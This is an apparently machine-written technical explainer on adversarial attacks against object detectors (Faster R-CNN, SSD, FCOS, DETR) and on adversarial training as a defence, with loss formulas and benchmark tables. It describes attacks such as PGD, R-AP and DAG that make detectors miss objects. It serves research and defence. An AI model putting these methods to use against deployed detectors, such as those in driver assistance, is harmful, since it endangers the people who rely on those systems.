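# Adversarial training of two-stage, single-stage and transformer-based object detectors

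## What are the three kinds of detector, and how is a detector adversarially trained?

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes around the objects in it, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and factory inspection lines all use detectors, and nearly all current detectors are neural networks. Like other neural networks for vision, they are vulnerable to small changes in their input. Someone who knows the network's weights can make almost all of the correct detections disappear by altering every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the defence with the best record so far, trains the detector on adversarial examples.

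Object detectors fall into three families. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out regions that might contain an object and then classify those regions. Single-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLO predict labelled boxes from the image in one pass. Transformer-based detectors, which began with DETR in 2020, produce a small fixed number of predictions and learn to match each object to exactly one of them. These designs differ in what an attacker can interfere with, and possibly in how much adversarial training can help.

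All three kinds of detector have two parts, a backbone and a detection head. The backbone turns the image into features, which are grids of numbers describing what the image looks like around each point. It is usually a network first trained to classify whole photographs, most often on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. The detection head is everything after the backbone, and it differs between the three kinds. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) point out in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that the two parts have developed largely separately, so the same backbone, such as ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer network), can be used with any of the three kinds of head.

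### Scoring a box

Suppose the true box around a car measures 100 by 100 pixels, and a detector draws a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 75 × 100 = 7,500 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,500 = 12,500 pixels. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the shared area divided by the total area covered, which here is 0.6. If the box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 5,000 pixels out of 15,000 and the IoU drops to 0.33.

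The standard accuracy score, average precision (AP), builds on this. AP50 counts a detection as correct if its label is right and its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true object not already matched to a more confident detection. The evaluator sorts all detections by confidence and works down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Averaging precision over the levels of recall, and then over the classes, gives a score from 0 to 100. Plain AP is the mean of this score at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The box that is 25 pixels off counts as correct for AP50 but fails seven of the ten thresholds in AP, so an attack that only shifts boxes slightly will lower AP well before it lowers AP50.

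Each object can be matched to only one box, so a second box on the same car is an error. Most detectors produce many such duplicates and delete them with non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the most confident box remaining. With a threshold of 0.45, NMS deletes a copy of the car's box shifted by 25 pixels but keeps one shifted by 50 pixels, which could be a second car.

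### One street photograph, three pipelines

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a two-stage design. Given a 1000 by 600 pixel photograph of a street with a parked car, a bicycle and two pedestrians, the backbone reduces the image to a grid of about 60 by 40 cells. A small network called the region proposal network slides over this grid and scores nine anchors at each cell, roughly 20,000 in total. Anchors are preset boxes in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, the network outputs an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object at all) and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit. NMS at a threshold of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 region proposals, and at test time the top 300 go to the second stage. These proposals have no class labels yet. The second stage pools the backbone's features under each proposal, labels it with a class or "background",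 and adjusts the box again. A last round of NMS within each class should leave four boxes, one for each object.

The second stage cannot label an object that no proposal covers, so accuracy depends on how the first stage ranks its proposals by objectness. When Ren and colleagues gave a fixed second stage the 100 top-ranked proposals, it reached an average precision of 55.1 on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 classes. With 100 proposals drawn at random, it reached 44.6.

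*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) skips the proposals. It resizes the image to 300 by 300 pixels, passes it through the backbone, and adds layers that produce progressively coarser grids. Six of these grids, from 38 by 38 cells down to a single cell, have four or six anchors per cell (the paper's term is "default boxes"), for a total of 8,732. Fine grids handle small objects and coarse grids handle large ones. For each anchor, SSD outputs four box adjustments and a score for every class, including background. It drops anything with a score below 0.01, applies NMS within each class at a threshold of 0.45, and keeps at most 200 detections. Liu and colleagues describe SSD as close to a region proposal network that classifies objects directly instead of passing boxes to a second classifier. It ran at 59 images per second against 7 for Faster R-CNN and was slightly more accurate on PASCAL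 VOC (74.3 against 73.2), though it was noticeably weak on small objects.

YOLO is also single-stage, but its many versions differ considerably. The first produced only 98 boxes per image and had no anchors; later versions added them. This is why *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies YOLO as anchor-free and YOLOv4 as anchor-based, while *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies YOLO as anchor-based. Unlike SSD, many versions also output a separate objectness score, and an attacker can try to lower that score too.

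FCOS is the usual example of a modern single-stage detector without anchors. Every location on its feature grids predicts a box directly. *LipSSD* (2026), an attempt to build robustness into single-stage detectors, describes FCOS as having five grids, with cells 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels apart. Each grid feeds one branch that predicts classes and another that predicts boxes. For the street photograph, the grids have more than 12,000 locations in total. FCOS also outputs a "centre-ness" score, which is 1 in the middle of an object and falls towards 0 at its edges. This score lowers the ranking of the poor boxes that off-centre locations tend to produce. NMS then removes the duplicates, as in SSD.

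DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, also starts with an ordinary backbone, which turns the photograph into a coarse grid of roughly 600 cells. But its detection head is a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The first half, the encoder, lets every cell exchange information with every other. The second half, the decoder, takes in 100 queries, which are learned slots with no preset position or size. Each query gathers information from the grid and the other queries, and ends up as either one box with a class label or "no object". On the street photograph, four queries should return an object and the other 96 should return "no object".

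DETR does not use NMS. The queries exchange information inside the decoder, and *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) credits this exchange with removing duplicates, since the training loss rewards only one prediction per object. Carion and colleagues tested this by adding NMS after each decoder layer. It improved accuracy after the first layer, where the queries have hardly interacted, and slightly reduced it after the last ones. On COCO, the standard benchmark with 80 classes, DETR matched a well-tuned Faster R-CNN of the same size at 42.0 AP. It was much better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6), and it needed 500 passes through the data, compared with 109 for Faster R-CNN. Later variants train faster, including *DN-DETR* (2022), the transformer-based detector in the comparison below.

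### Attacking a detector

A detector's training loss adds up two kinds of error. For an image with $K$ objects, Li and colleagues' definition amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{class}(y_i, \hat{y}_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{reg} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{box}(b_i, \hat{b}_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_d = \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \mathcal{L}_{reg}$$

where $y_i$ and $b_i$ are the true class and box of object $i$, and the hats mark what the detector predicted. The first sum is the classification loss and grows when labels are wrong. The second is the regression loss and grows when boxes are off. Working detectors complicate this a little: most also penalise predictions that label background as an object, and those with an objectness score add a term for it.

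Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights to lower this loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. The standard way to do so is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which updates the perturbation $\delta$ in small steps:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_t} \mathcal{L})\big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by the same step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, then limits its total change from the original image to the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most four levels. Li and colleagues take 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, which at 4/255 means one level at a time. This was the most damaging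 of the four step sizes they tried. Earlier studies of robust detectors used a step as large as the whole budget, a weaker attack that makes a defence look stronger than it is.

Unlike a classifier, which has one loss for an attacker to raise, a detector has several, so the attacker's choice matters. The classification attack raises only $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ and the regression attack only $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$. The class-weighted attack raises both, weighting each object according to how many objects of its class are in the image. Without the weights, twenty pedestrians would dominate the summed loss over a single bus, and the attack would use most of its perturbation budget on the pedestrians. In all three cases the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and computes gradients through both the backbone and the detection head. Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish attacks by their effect.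 Some make objects vanish, some create false objects, and some swap labels. A fourth kind gives NMS so many spurious boxes to process that the detector becomes too slow to use.

With ordinary training, there is almost no resistance to any of this. Li and colleagues attacked three detectors, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, on the 5,000 test images of COCO with a budget of 4/255:

| AP50 on COCO, ordinary training | Unaltered images | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-weighted attack |
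|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FCOS (single-stage) | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR (transformer-based) | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

Without an attack, the three detectors score within 1.3 points of one another, and the classification attack reduces each to 1.4 or below. Under the regression attack, FCOS and DN-DETR keep a few points while Faster R-CNN keeps none, which may reflect their designs. But a detector that scores 6 out of 100 is useless in practice, so these scores are not a good reason to choose one architecture over another. Any difference in robustness between the families would have to appear after adversarial training.

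### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that nearly everyone now uses:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

For an image $x$ with labels $y$, the attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the defender perturbs each batch of images with PGD and then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. For a detector, the detection loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ replaces $\mathcal{L}$. In plain adversarial training, the attack maximizes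 the unmodified total loss. In other methods, the attack used during training maximizes one of the two sums or a weighted version.

If PGD found the exact inner maximum, a low training loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation does much harm to the training images. PGD only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues argue that the approximation is good. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. But their evidence comes from classifiers of small images. A detector trained against attacks on one of its losses could still be vulnerable to attacks on another, so it makes sense to test with all three attacks.

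The obvious drawback is cost. Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training with $K$ steps takes about $K + 1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. Detectors work on large images and are slow to train to begin with. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, found a way round this. A backward pass computes how the loss changes with every weight, and the same pass can also yield how the loss changes with every pixel. Standard adversarial training uses these two results in separate passes; "free" training uses both at once:

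1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation $\delta$, which is zero at the very start.
2. Run the batch through the detector and compute the loss.
3. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels.
4. Move the weights a step in the direction that lowers the loss. Move $\delta$ by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it, and clip the result to the budget.
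5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the same batch until it has had $m$ turns, then go on to the next batch, starting from the $\delta$ left over from the last one.

Dividing the number of passes through the dataset by $m$ keeps the total number of updates the same, so the procedure takes about as much compute as ordinary training. The attack it produces is coarse because each step is as large as the full perturbation budget. Each pixel's perturbation can only be $-\epsilon$, 0 or $+\epsilon$, whereas a 20-step PGD attack at test time can also produce values in between.

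The coarseness seems to do little harm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Shafahi and colleagues compared free training at $m = 8$ with seven-step PGD training. Free training kept 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and took 785 minutes, compared with 45.8% and 5,418 minutes for PGD training. Both methods lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 95.0% with ordinary training to 86.0% with free training and 87.3% with PGD training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes that free training still needs more than ten hours to produce a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, while a well-tuned ordinary training run takes minutes.

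Li and colleagues adapted free training to detectors by using the detection loss, and set the number of replays to $m = 4$. They tested this choice with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC at a perturbation budget of 8/255, starting from an adversarially pre-trained backbone. With two replays, AP50 was 75.7 on clean images and 25.7 under the classification attack, compared with 69.7 and 32.2 for four replays and 64.7 and 31.1 for six. Full ten-step PGD training reached 68.9 and 32.4, practically the same as four replays, but took around ten times the computation. The comparison covers only one detector and one dataset, but it is decent evidence that results from free training are not an artefact of using less computation. Researchers also still use free training for classifiers, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

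### Which prediction answers for which object?

The detection loss compares prediction $i$ with object $i$, which assumes that predictions have already been matched to objects. SSD makes 8,732 predictions even for a photograph with four objects, so a rule must first decide which predictions to compare with the car, which with the bicycle, and which should be classified as background. This step is called label assignment. Liu and colleagues call it a central step in training SSD, and every family of detector needs some version of it.

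The first stage of Faster R-CNN assigns anchors to objects by overlap. An anchor is assigned to an object if their IoU exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor overlaps that object better. An anchor whose IoU with every object is below 0.3 counts as background, and those in between are left out of the loss. SSD uses a single threshold of 0.5 and also guarantees each object its best match. FCOS has no anchors, so it uses position instead. *DSLA* (2022) summarises its rule as assigning a location to an object if the location falls inside the true box and the box is the right size for that grid. All these rules compare the true boxes with places that the designers fixed in advance, so an attacker who changes pixels cannot change the assignments.

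DETR has no fixed places. During training it computes a cost for every pairing of an object with a query, and the Hungarian algorithm, a classic method for optimal pairing, finds the one-to-one matching with the lowest total. The cost of giving object $i$ to query $j$ is

$$-\hat{p}_j(c_i) + \mathcal{L}_{box}(b_i, \hat{b}_j)$$

where $\hat{p}_j(c_i)$ is the probability that query $j$ gives to the object's true class and the second term measures how far its box is from the true one. Carion and colleagues write that this matching plays the same role as the overlap rules for anchors and proposals, and they name the one-to-one requirement as the main difference. For adversarial training another difference matters at least as much: both terms of the cost are predictions, and predictions depend on the pixels. Suppose two queries put equally good boxes on the parked car, with probabilities of 0.6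 and 0.5 for "car". The first gets the car, and the second has to answer "no object". A perturbation that cuts the first probability to 0.4 swaps their roles, and the next weight update pushes each query the opposite way.

In DETR, a change to the image can alter which prediction is matched to which object during training. Faster R-CNN is a mixed case. Its anchors are fixed, but its second stage trains on region proposals, which Ren and colleagues note are functions of the input image. In SSD, the overlap rule fixes which anchors are matched to objects, but an attacker can still influence which background anchors count toward the loss, because SSD includes only those with the highest loss, at most three for each matched anchor.

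This does not show whether a movable assignment helps the attacker or hinders training. There is some reason to expect trouble, because the matching is unstable even without an attacker. *DN-DETR* measured this instability on ordinary images and attributed DETR's slow training to it. Its remedy, which *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) also describes, is to give the decoder extra inputs during training, made by adding noise to the true boxes and labels. Each of these inputs has a known target, so this part of the loss needs no matching.

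## What do region proposals expose to attack, and what does training repair?

Faster R-CNN depends on its region proposals in two ways, while SSD and FCOS have no proposal step. At test time, the second stage can only label objects that some proposal covers, and several attacks exploit this. During training, the position of each proposal also determines which label the second stage should learn for it. This follows from the training rules, but nobody seems to have measured how much it matters.

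### Two stages, four losses

The region proposal network has two losses, one for objectness and one for the box. For anchor $a$, let $p_a$ be the predicted objectness and $t_a$ the four box adjustments. Ren and colleagues train the network to minimise

$$L_{RPN} = \sum_a \big[\, w_1\, \ell_{obj}(p_a, p_a^*) + w_2\, p_a^*\, \ell_{box}(t_a, t_a^*) \,\big]$$

Stars mark the training targets. The target $p_a^*$ is 1 for an anchor that matches an object and 0 for background, so background anchors add nothing to the box loss. The constants $w_1$ and $w_2$ give the two losses roughly equal weight. Box adjustments are relative to the anchor. For example, if the centre of a car 100 pixels wide lies 8 pixels to the right of the centre of a 128-pixel anchor, the target horizontal shift is 8/128, or about 0.06, and the target width adjustment is log(100/128), or about −0.25. Background anchors vastly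 outnumber those that match an object, so each training step uses a random sample of 256 anchors, at most half of which match an object.

The second stage adds two more losses, which come from Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*, a predecessor that took its proposals from a separate algorithm. For a proposal whose true class is $u$, with $u = 0$ for background, the loss is

$$L_{head} = -\log p_u + \lambda\,[u \geq 1]\,L_{loc}(t^u, v)$$

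Here $p_u$ is the predicted probability of the true class, $t^u$ is the predicted correction to the proposal, and $v$ is the correction that would move the proposal exactly onto the true box. The bracket equals 1 for real objects and 0 for background, which has no true box. The total loss is the sum of the two stages' losses, as in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). PGD on this total targets all four losses at once. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the proposals can leave out the two second-stage losses.

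The usual gradients for two-stage detectors omit one path from pixels to loss. The second stage's losses depend on where the proposals lie, and the proposals depend on the image, but the joint training scheme that Ren and colleagues released treats proposals as fixed boxes during the backward pass. They found that this scheme gave similar accuracy to training the stages in alternation and took 25–50% less time. A PGD attack that reuses this backward pass can move proposals by raising the proposal network's own losses, but it has no gradient for how moving them would affect the second stage. Attacks on two-stage detectors may therefore be somewhat weaker than they could be, which would make the detectors look more robust than they are.

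### Starving the second stage

The most direct attack on proposals is R-AP, from Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*. (This is a different group from Li, Chen and Hu, who ran the backbone study.) R-AP ignores the second stage entirely. It selects the proposals that have an objectness score above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with a real object, then changes the image to minimise

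$$\sum_j z_j \log s_j + \sum_j z_j \big[(\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j - \tau)^2\big]$$

where $z_j$ is 1 for the selected proposals and 0 for the others, $s_j$ is the objectness score, and the $\Delta$ terms are the four predicted box adjustments. The first sum, the label loss, falls as objectness falls. On the street photograph from the previous section, the car's proposals would sink in the ranking until none of them made the top 300 that go to the second stage. The second sum, the shape loss, pulls every adjustment towards $\tau$ = 100,000, a value far beyond anything a real box needs, so the proposals slide off the car. Either way, the second stage has nothing useful to classify, however good its classifier is.

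R-AP's published $\tau$ is so large that the slope of the shape loss with respect to each box adjustment is about 200,000, while the slope of the label loss with respect to the raw objectness output is at most 1. R-AP adds the two losses without weights and then rescales the combined gradient, so if the code follows the formula, the label loss should have little effect on the attack.

R-AP takes up to 210 steps. It limits overall distortion rather than the change to each pixel, requiring a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels. That allows a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255, similar to changing every pixel by 8/255, although individual pixels may change by more. Li, Tian and colleagues computed perturbations on the proposal networks of five Faster R-CNN detectors with different backbones and tested them on 3,000 COCO images. Random noise reduced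 AP50 by less than one point.

| AP50 on COCO under R-AP | No attack | Perturbation from its own proposal network | Most damaging perturbation from another backbone | All five perturbations combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 59.2 | 5.1 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet | 47.1 | 11.0 | 34.8 | 26.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 47.9 | 31.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.5 | 16.8 | 52.7 | 37.9 |
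| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 64.8 | 17.3 | 55.5 | 41.4 |

Attacking the first stage alone is enough to ruin the detector. But the table gives only modest support for Li, Tian and colleagues' further claim that the proposal network is a shared weak point, through which an attacker could hit many detectors without knowing their details. All five detectors have the same kind of proposal network, yet a perturbation loses most of its effect when the backbone changes. The combined perturbation does better, and it also lowered the scores of R-FCN, another two-stage detector, from 60.1 to 47.0, and Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects as well as boxing them, from 60.3 to 43.6.

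These results don't show that starvation causes all of the damage. Both stages read the same backbone features, so a perturbation that spoils them for the proposal network probably spoils them for the classifier too. Giving the second stage an attacked image with the proposals from the clean one could separate the two effects.

Experiments on clean images suggest that the second stage can work with fairly poor proposals. In Ren and colleagues' test with a fixed second stage, the detector scored 56.8 with the 300 top-ranked proposals and 52.1 when their boxes were left unadjusted, as plain anchors. With proposals chosen at random instead of by rank, it scored 51.4 with 300 and 55.8 with 1,000. An attack that only scrambled the ranking would therefore achieve little against a detector that kept 1,000 proposals. To deprive the second stage of good proposals, an attack has to remove or displace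 nearly all of them.

An attacker can also lower an object's score without changing the object. With a VGG-16 backbone, each objectness score depends on a region 228 pixels wide, while the smallest anchors are about 128 pixels wide, so changing the pavement around a pedestrian can lower the pedestrian's objectness. CAP, an attack in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, targets the surroundings, lowering object scores there and raising background scores. *G-UAP* (Wu et al., 2019) computes a single perturbation for all images that makes the proposal network classify objects as background. Nguyen and colleagues list 23 attacks and classify only three, R-AP, G-UAP and CAP, as attacks on region proposals. Most of the others target the class scores.

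*TransRPN* also attacks the proposal network and reports perturbations that transfer to SSD and YOLO. Neither has a proposal network, so a loss of proposals can't explain the transfer. More likely, the perturbations damage features that detectors with different architectures share.

### Attacking proposals that move

Moving proposals can also get in the attacker's way. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, ran into this with DAG (Dense Adversary Generation), an early attack on Faster R-CNN. DAG targets the second stage's class scores. It picks a random wrong class $l'_n$ for each proposal $t_n$ with true class $l_n$, and lowers

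$$\sum_n \big[ f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n) \big]$$

where $f_c$ is the score for class $c$ before conversion to a probability. At each step, DAG drops the proposals that the detector already gets wrong and computes the gradient for the remaining ones. It stops when none remain or after 150 steps.

Attacking only the 300 or so proposals that the detector produces on the clean image can fail, because the perturbed image yields different proposals, which the second stage may still classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the NMS threshold in the proposal network from 0.7 to 0.9, so that more overlapping boxes survive, about 3,000 per image. They attacked those with an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.1 for its class. This set is so dense that almost any new proposal lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked, and the misclassification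 carries over. The attack grew stronger as the number of proposals increased.

On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, DAG cut the average precision of Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 69.1 to 5.9. When the rows and columns of the perturbation were shuffled, precision stayed at 68.7, so the damage came from the pattern of the perturbation rather than its size. DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of its perturbations, but their root-mean-square size was only 0.4 to 0.7 levels out of 255. Because region proposals move as the image changes, the attacker had to cover more boxes, but this gave the detector little protection.

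DAG's transfer results also point to the backbone, since sharing a backbone mattered more in them than sharing a detection head. A perturbation from a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone, ZFNet, lowered the VGG-16 detector's score only from 68.9 to 66.6. A perturbation from a segmentation network, which was also built on VGG-16 but labels pixels and has no proposals, lowered it to 56.3.

Later comparisons disagree about whether two-stage detectors are harder to attack. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that DAG succeeds more than 90% of the time on single-stage detectors and less often on two-stage ones, but its own attack succeeds about equally often on both (93.25% and 92.47%). *ColorFD* (2026), which attacks aircraft detectors for aerial imagery without access to the network's internals, had a smaller advantage over its baselines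 on Faster R-CNN. It suggests hidden proposals are the likely reason, but they would not protect against an attacker who knows the weights. Nguyen and colleagues ran a white-box attack, in which the attacker does know them, for ten steps at a budget of 10/255. Faster R-CNN fell from 58.1 to 25.8 and YOLOv3 from 52.8 to 21.7, a similar share of each detector's accuracy. The two also have different backbones, so even the small difference between them may not come from the proposals.

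*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) optimises the outline of a shape to fool infrared detectors. Against Faster R-CNN, the attack's loss jointly suppresses the outputs of both stages. Average precision collapsed for both Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, a single-stage detector, but fell only modestly for two YOLO versions, so having a proposal stage doesn't explain the difference.

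### When a perturbation changes the training target

An adversarial perturbation doesn't change the first stage's training targets, but it can change the second stage's by moving the proposals they depend on. Girshick's rule assigns a proposal the class of the object it overlaps if their IoU is at least 0.5, and labels it background if the IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5. Each training step uses 64 proposals per image, a quarter of them with an IoU of at least 0.5.

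In the earlier example of the 100 by 100 pixel car, a proposal 25 pixels too far to the right has an IoU of 0.6, so the second stage should learn to label it "car" and move it 25 pixels back. If a perturbation pushes the proposal another 25 pixels to the right, the IoU drops to 0.33, the target becomes "background", and the box loss for this proposal disappears. The target switches at a displacement of about 33 pixels, so a push of 9 pixels would have been enough.

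Suppose the second stage gives the proposal a probability of 0.9 for "car" and 0.05 for "background" in both positions. Its classification loss rises from −log 0.9, about 0.1, to −log 0.05, about 3.0, even though its prediction hasn't changed. The next weight update pushes the second stage towards classifying this box as background.

Ordinary training also treats a box that covers only half a car as background, so giving a displaced proposal that label is not wrong in itself. But if the perturbation displaces all of the car's proposals, the second stage gets no "car" example from that image, and so no training in recognising a car or correcting a badly placed box, which it needs to do under attack. The box loss rises as a proposal is pushed up to 33 pixels away from the car and vanishes beyond that, so an attack that maximises this loss does best by stopping just short of the threshold.

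Standard code reduces the problem by adding the true boxes to the proposals during training, so the car always has at least one example with an IoU of 1, whatever the perturbation does. However, a true box needs no correction, so it helps the second stage learn the label but does little to teach it to correct a displaced box.

No published experiment seems to have isolated how much any of this hurts adversarial training, so the effect is only inferred from the rules. Researchers could test it by training one detector in the usual way and another in which each proposal keeps the label it had on the clean image, which is possible because every proposal starts from a known anchor. If the second detector were clearly more robust, shifting targets would be a drawback of the two-stage design.

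### What plain adversarial training recovers

Li, Chen and Hu trained and attacked Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a ResNet-50 backbone with ordinary pre-training. They trained the detector on the 16,551 clean VOC images, then adversarially for 24 epochs. Besides plain adversarial training, they tried two methods that choose the training attack differently. MTD raises the larger of the two losses for each object, and CWAT uses the class-weighted attack.

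| Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, AP50 | Clean images | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |

After plain adversarial training, a detector that had failed completely under attack still finds a fair number of objects, but its clean accuracy drops by 21.9 points. It keeps about two-thirds of this reduced clean accuracy under the regression attack and about one-third under the classification attack. Part of the gap comes from the metric, because AP50 still counts a detection as correct when its box is 25 pixels off, but not when its label is wrong. MTD and CWAT do not clearly improve on plain adversarial training.

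The starting point matters more than the choice of training attack. When Li, Chen and Hu skipped the clean detection training and began adversarial training directly from the ImageNet backbone, with the same optimiser, clean AP50 was 44.6 instead of 58.5, and AP50 under the three attacks was 15.7, 34.6 and 16.4. Starting from a cleanly trained detector therefore added 13.9 points on clean images and 3.3 under the classification attack. Longer adversarial training, up to ten times the usual length, raised robustness slightly before it levelled off. Adversarial pre-training of the backbone helps much more, as a later section explains.

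It isn't clear which stage these gains come from. Plain adversarial training includes both of the proposal network's losses in the total, so the proposals have presumably become harder to disrupt. But none of the three test attacks specifically targets the proposals. When the detector misses a car under the classification attack, the first stage may have lost every proposal for it, or the second stage may have classified a good proposal as background. Measuring how many objects the proposals still cover on attacked images would settle this, as would running R-AP against the adversarially trained detector. Neither result seems to be available, and no 2025 or 2026 study appears to adversarially train the proposal network on its own.

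After the same adversarial training, Faster R-CNN performs about as well on COCO as FCOS and DN-DETR, which don't use region proposals. This is some indirect evidence that proposals are not a decisive weakness.

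## How do anchors shape the adversarial training of SSD-style detectors?

In Faster R-CNN, a perturbation can move a region proposal, which changes what the second stage learns. SSD has no proposals, only 8,732 fixed anchors. Changing the pixels moves neither the anchors nor the true boxes, so the training targets assigned to the anchors stay the same. If stable targets make adversarial training easier, SSD should benefit. Researchers also used SSD to develop the first adversarial training methods for detection, but the most impressive result from that period failed under a slightly different attack.

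### How anchors divide up the training

Most of SSD's anchors are on its finest grid, which has 38 by 38 cells with four anchors each, or 5,776 anchors. The next grid, 19 by 19 with six per cell, has 2,166, and the four coarser grids have the remaining 790. The anchors get larger as the grids get coarser, from about a tenth of the image's width to about nine tenths, and they come in square, wide and tall shapes.

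Suppose the parked car fills a square of 60 by 60 pixels once SSD has shrunk the photograph to 300 by 300. The 19 by 19 grid has square anchors of this size, spaced about 16 pixels apart. If one of them lines up with the car, its IoU is 1, and its four nearest neighbours have an IoU of 0.58. All five pass the threshold of 0.5, so SSD trains them, along with a few anchors of other shapes, to predict "car". The diagonal neighbours have an IoU of 0.37 and count as background, even though each covers more than half of the car. Liu and colleagues preferred this rule to matching each object with only its best anchor, because it lets the network give high scores to several overlapping boxes and leaves NMS to remove the duplicates.

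An anchor's target doesn't depend on pixel values, so the anchor one cell to the left of the car has the target "car, 16 pixels to the right" in both clean and attacked images.

Anchors also determine how much each object contributes to the loss. A stop sign of 20 by 20 pixels in the same image gets only the one match that SSD guarantees every object, because the smallest anchors are about 30 pixels wide and none has an IoU above 0.44 with the sign. The car has at least five matches. The loss is a sum over matched anchors, so the car contributes at least five times as many terms as the sign, and an attack on the total loss can raise it more by targeting the car. Plain adversarial training would then do less to make SSD robust to attacks on the sign.

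### Which negatives count

One part of SSD's loss does respond to the pixels. If $M$ is the set of $N$ matched anchors and $B$ the set of all the others, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{a \in M}\big(-\log p_a(c_a) + \ell_{box}(a)\big) + \max_{S \subset B,\ |S| \le 3N}\ \sum_{a \in S} -\log p_a(0)\Big]$$

where $p_a(c_a)$ is the probability that anchor $a$ gives to its object's class and $p_a(0)$ the probability it gives to background. The maximum in the last term is hard-negative mining, the rule that keeps only the three worst background anchors for each matched one. Without it, thousands of easy background anchors would swamp the few that match an object. Liu and colleagues found that mining made training faster and more stable.

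If the objects in the street photograph match 20 anchors, 60 of the other 8,712 enter the loss. On the clean image, many of these 60 will be near misses, such as the anchors diagonally next to the car's. If a perturbation makes an empty stretch of road look like a pedestrian, the background probability of the anchors there might fall from 0.99 to 0.05, which raises their loss from 0.01 to 3.0. These anchors then replace some of the near misses among the 60, and the next weight update trains SSD to treat that stretch of road as background.

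This probably helps adversarial training. An attacker changes pixels to raise the loss as much as possible, and hard negative mining selects the negatives that add most to it, so the two combine into a single maximization. No anchor's target changes from "car" to "background" during this maximization.

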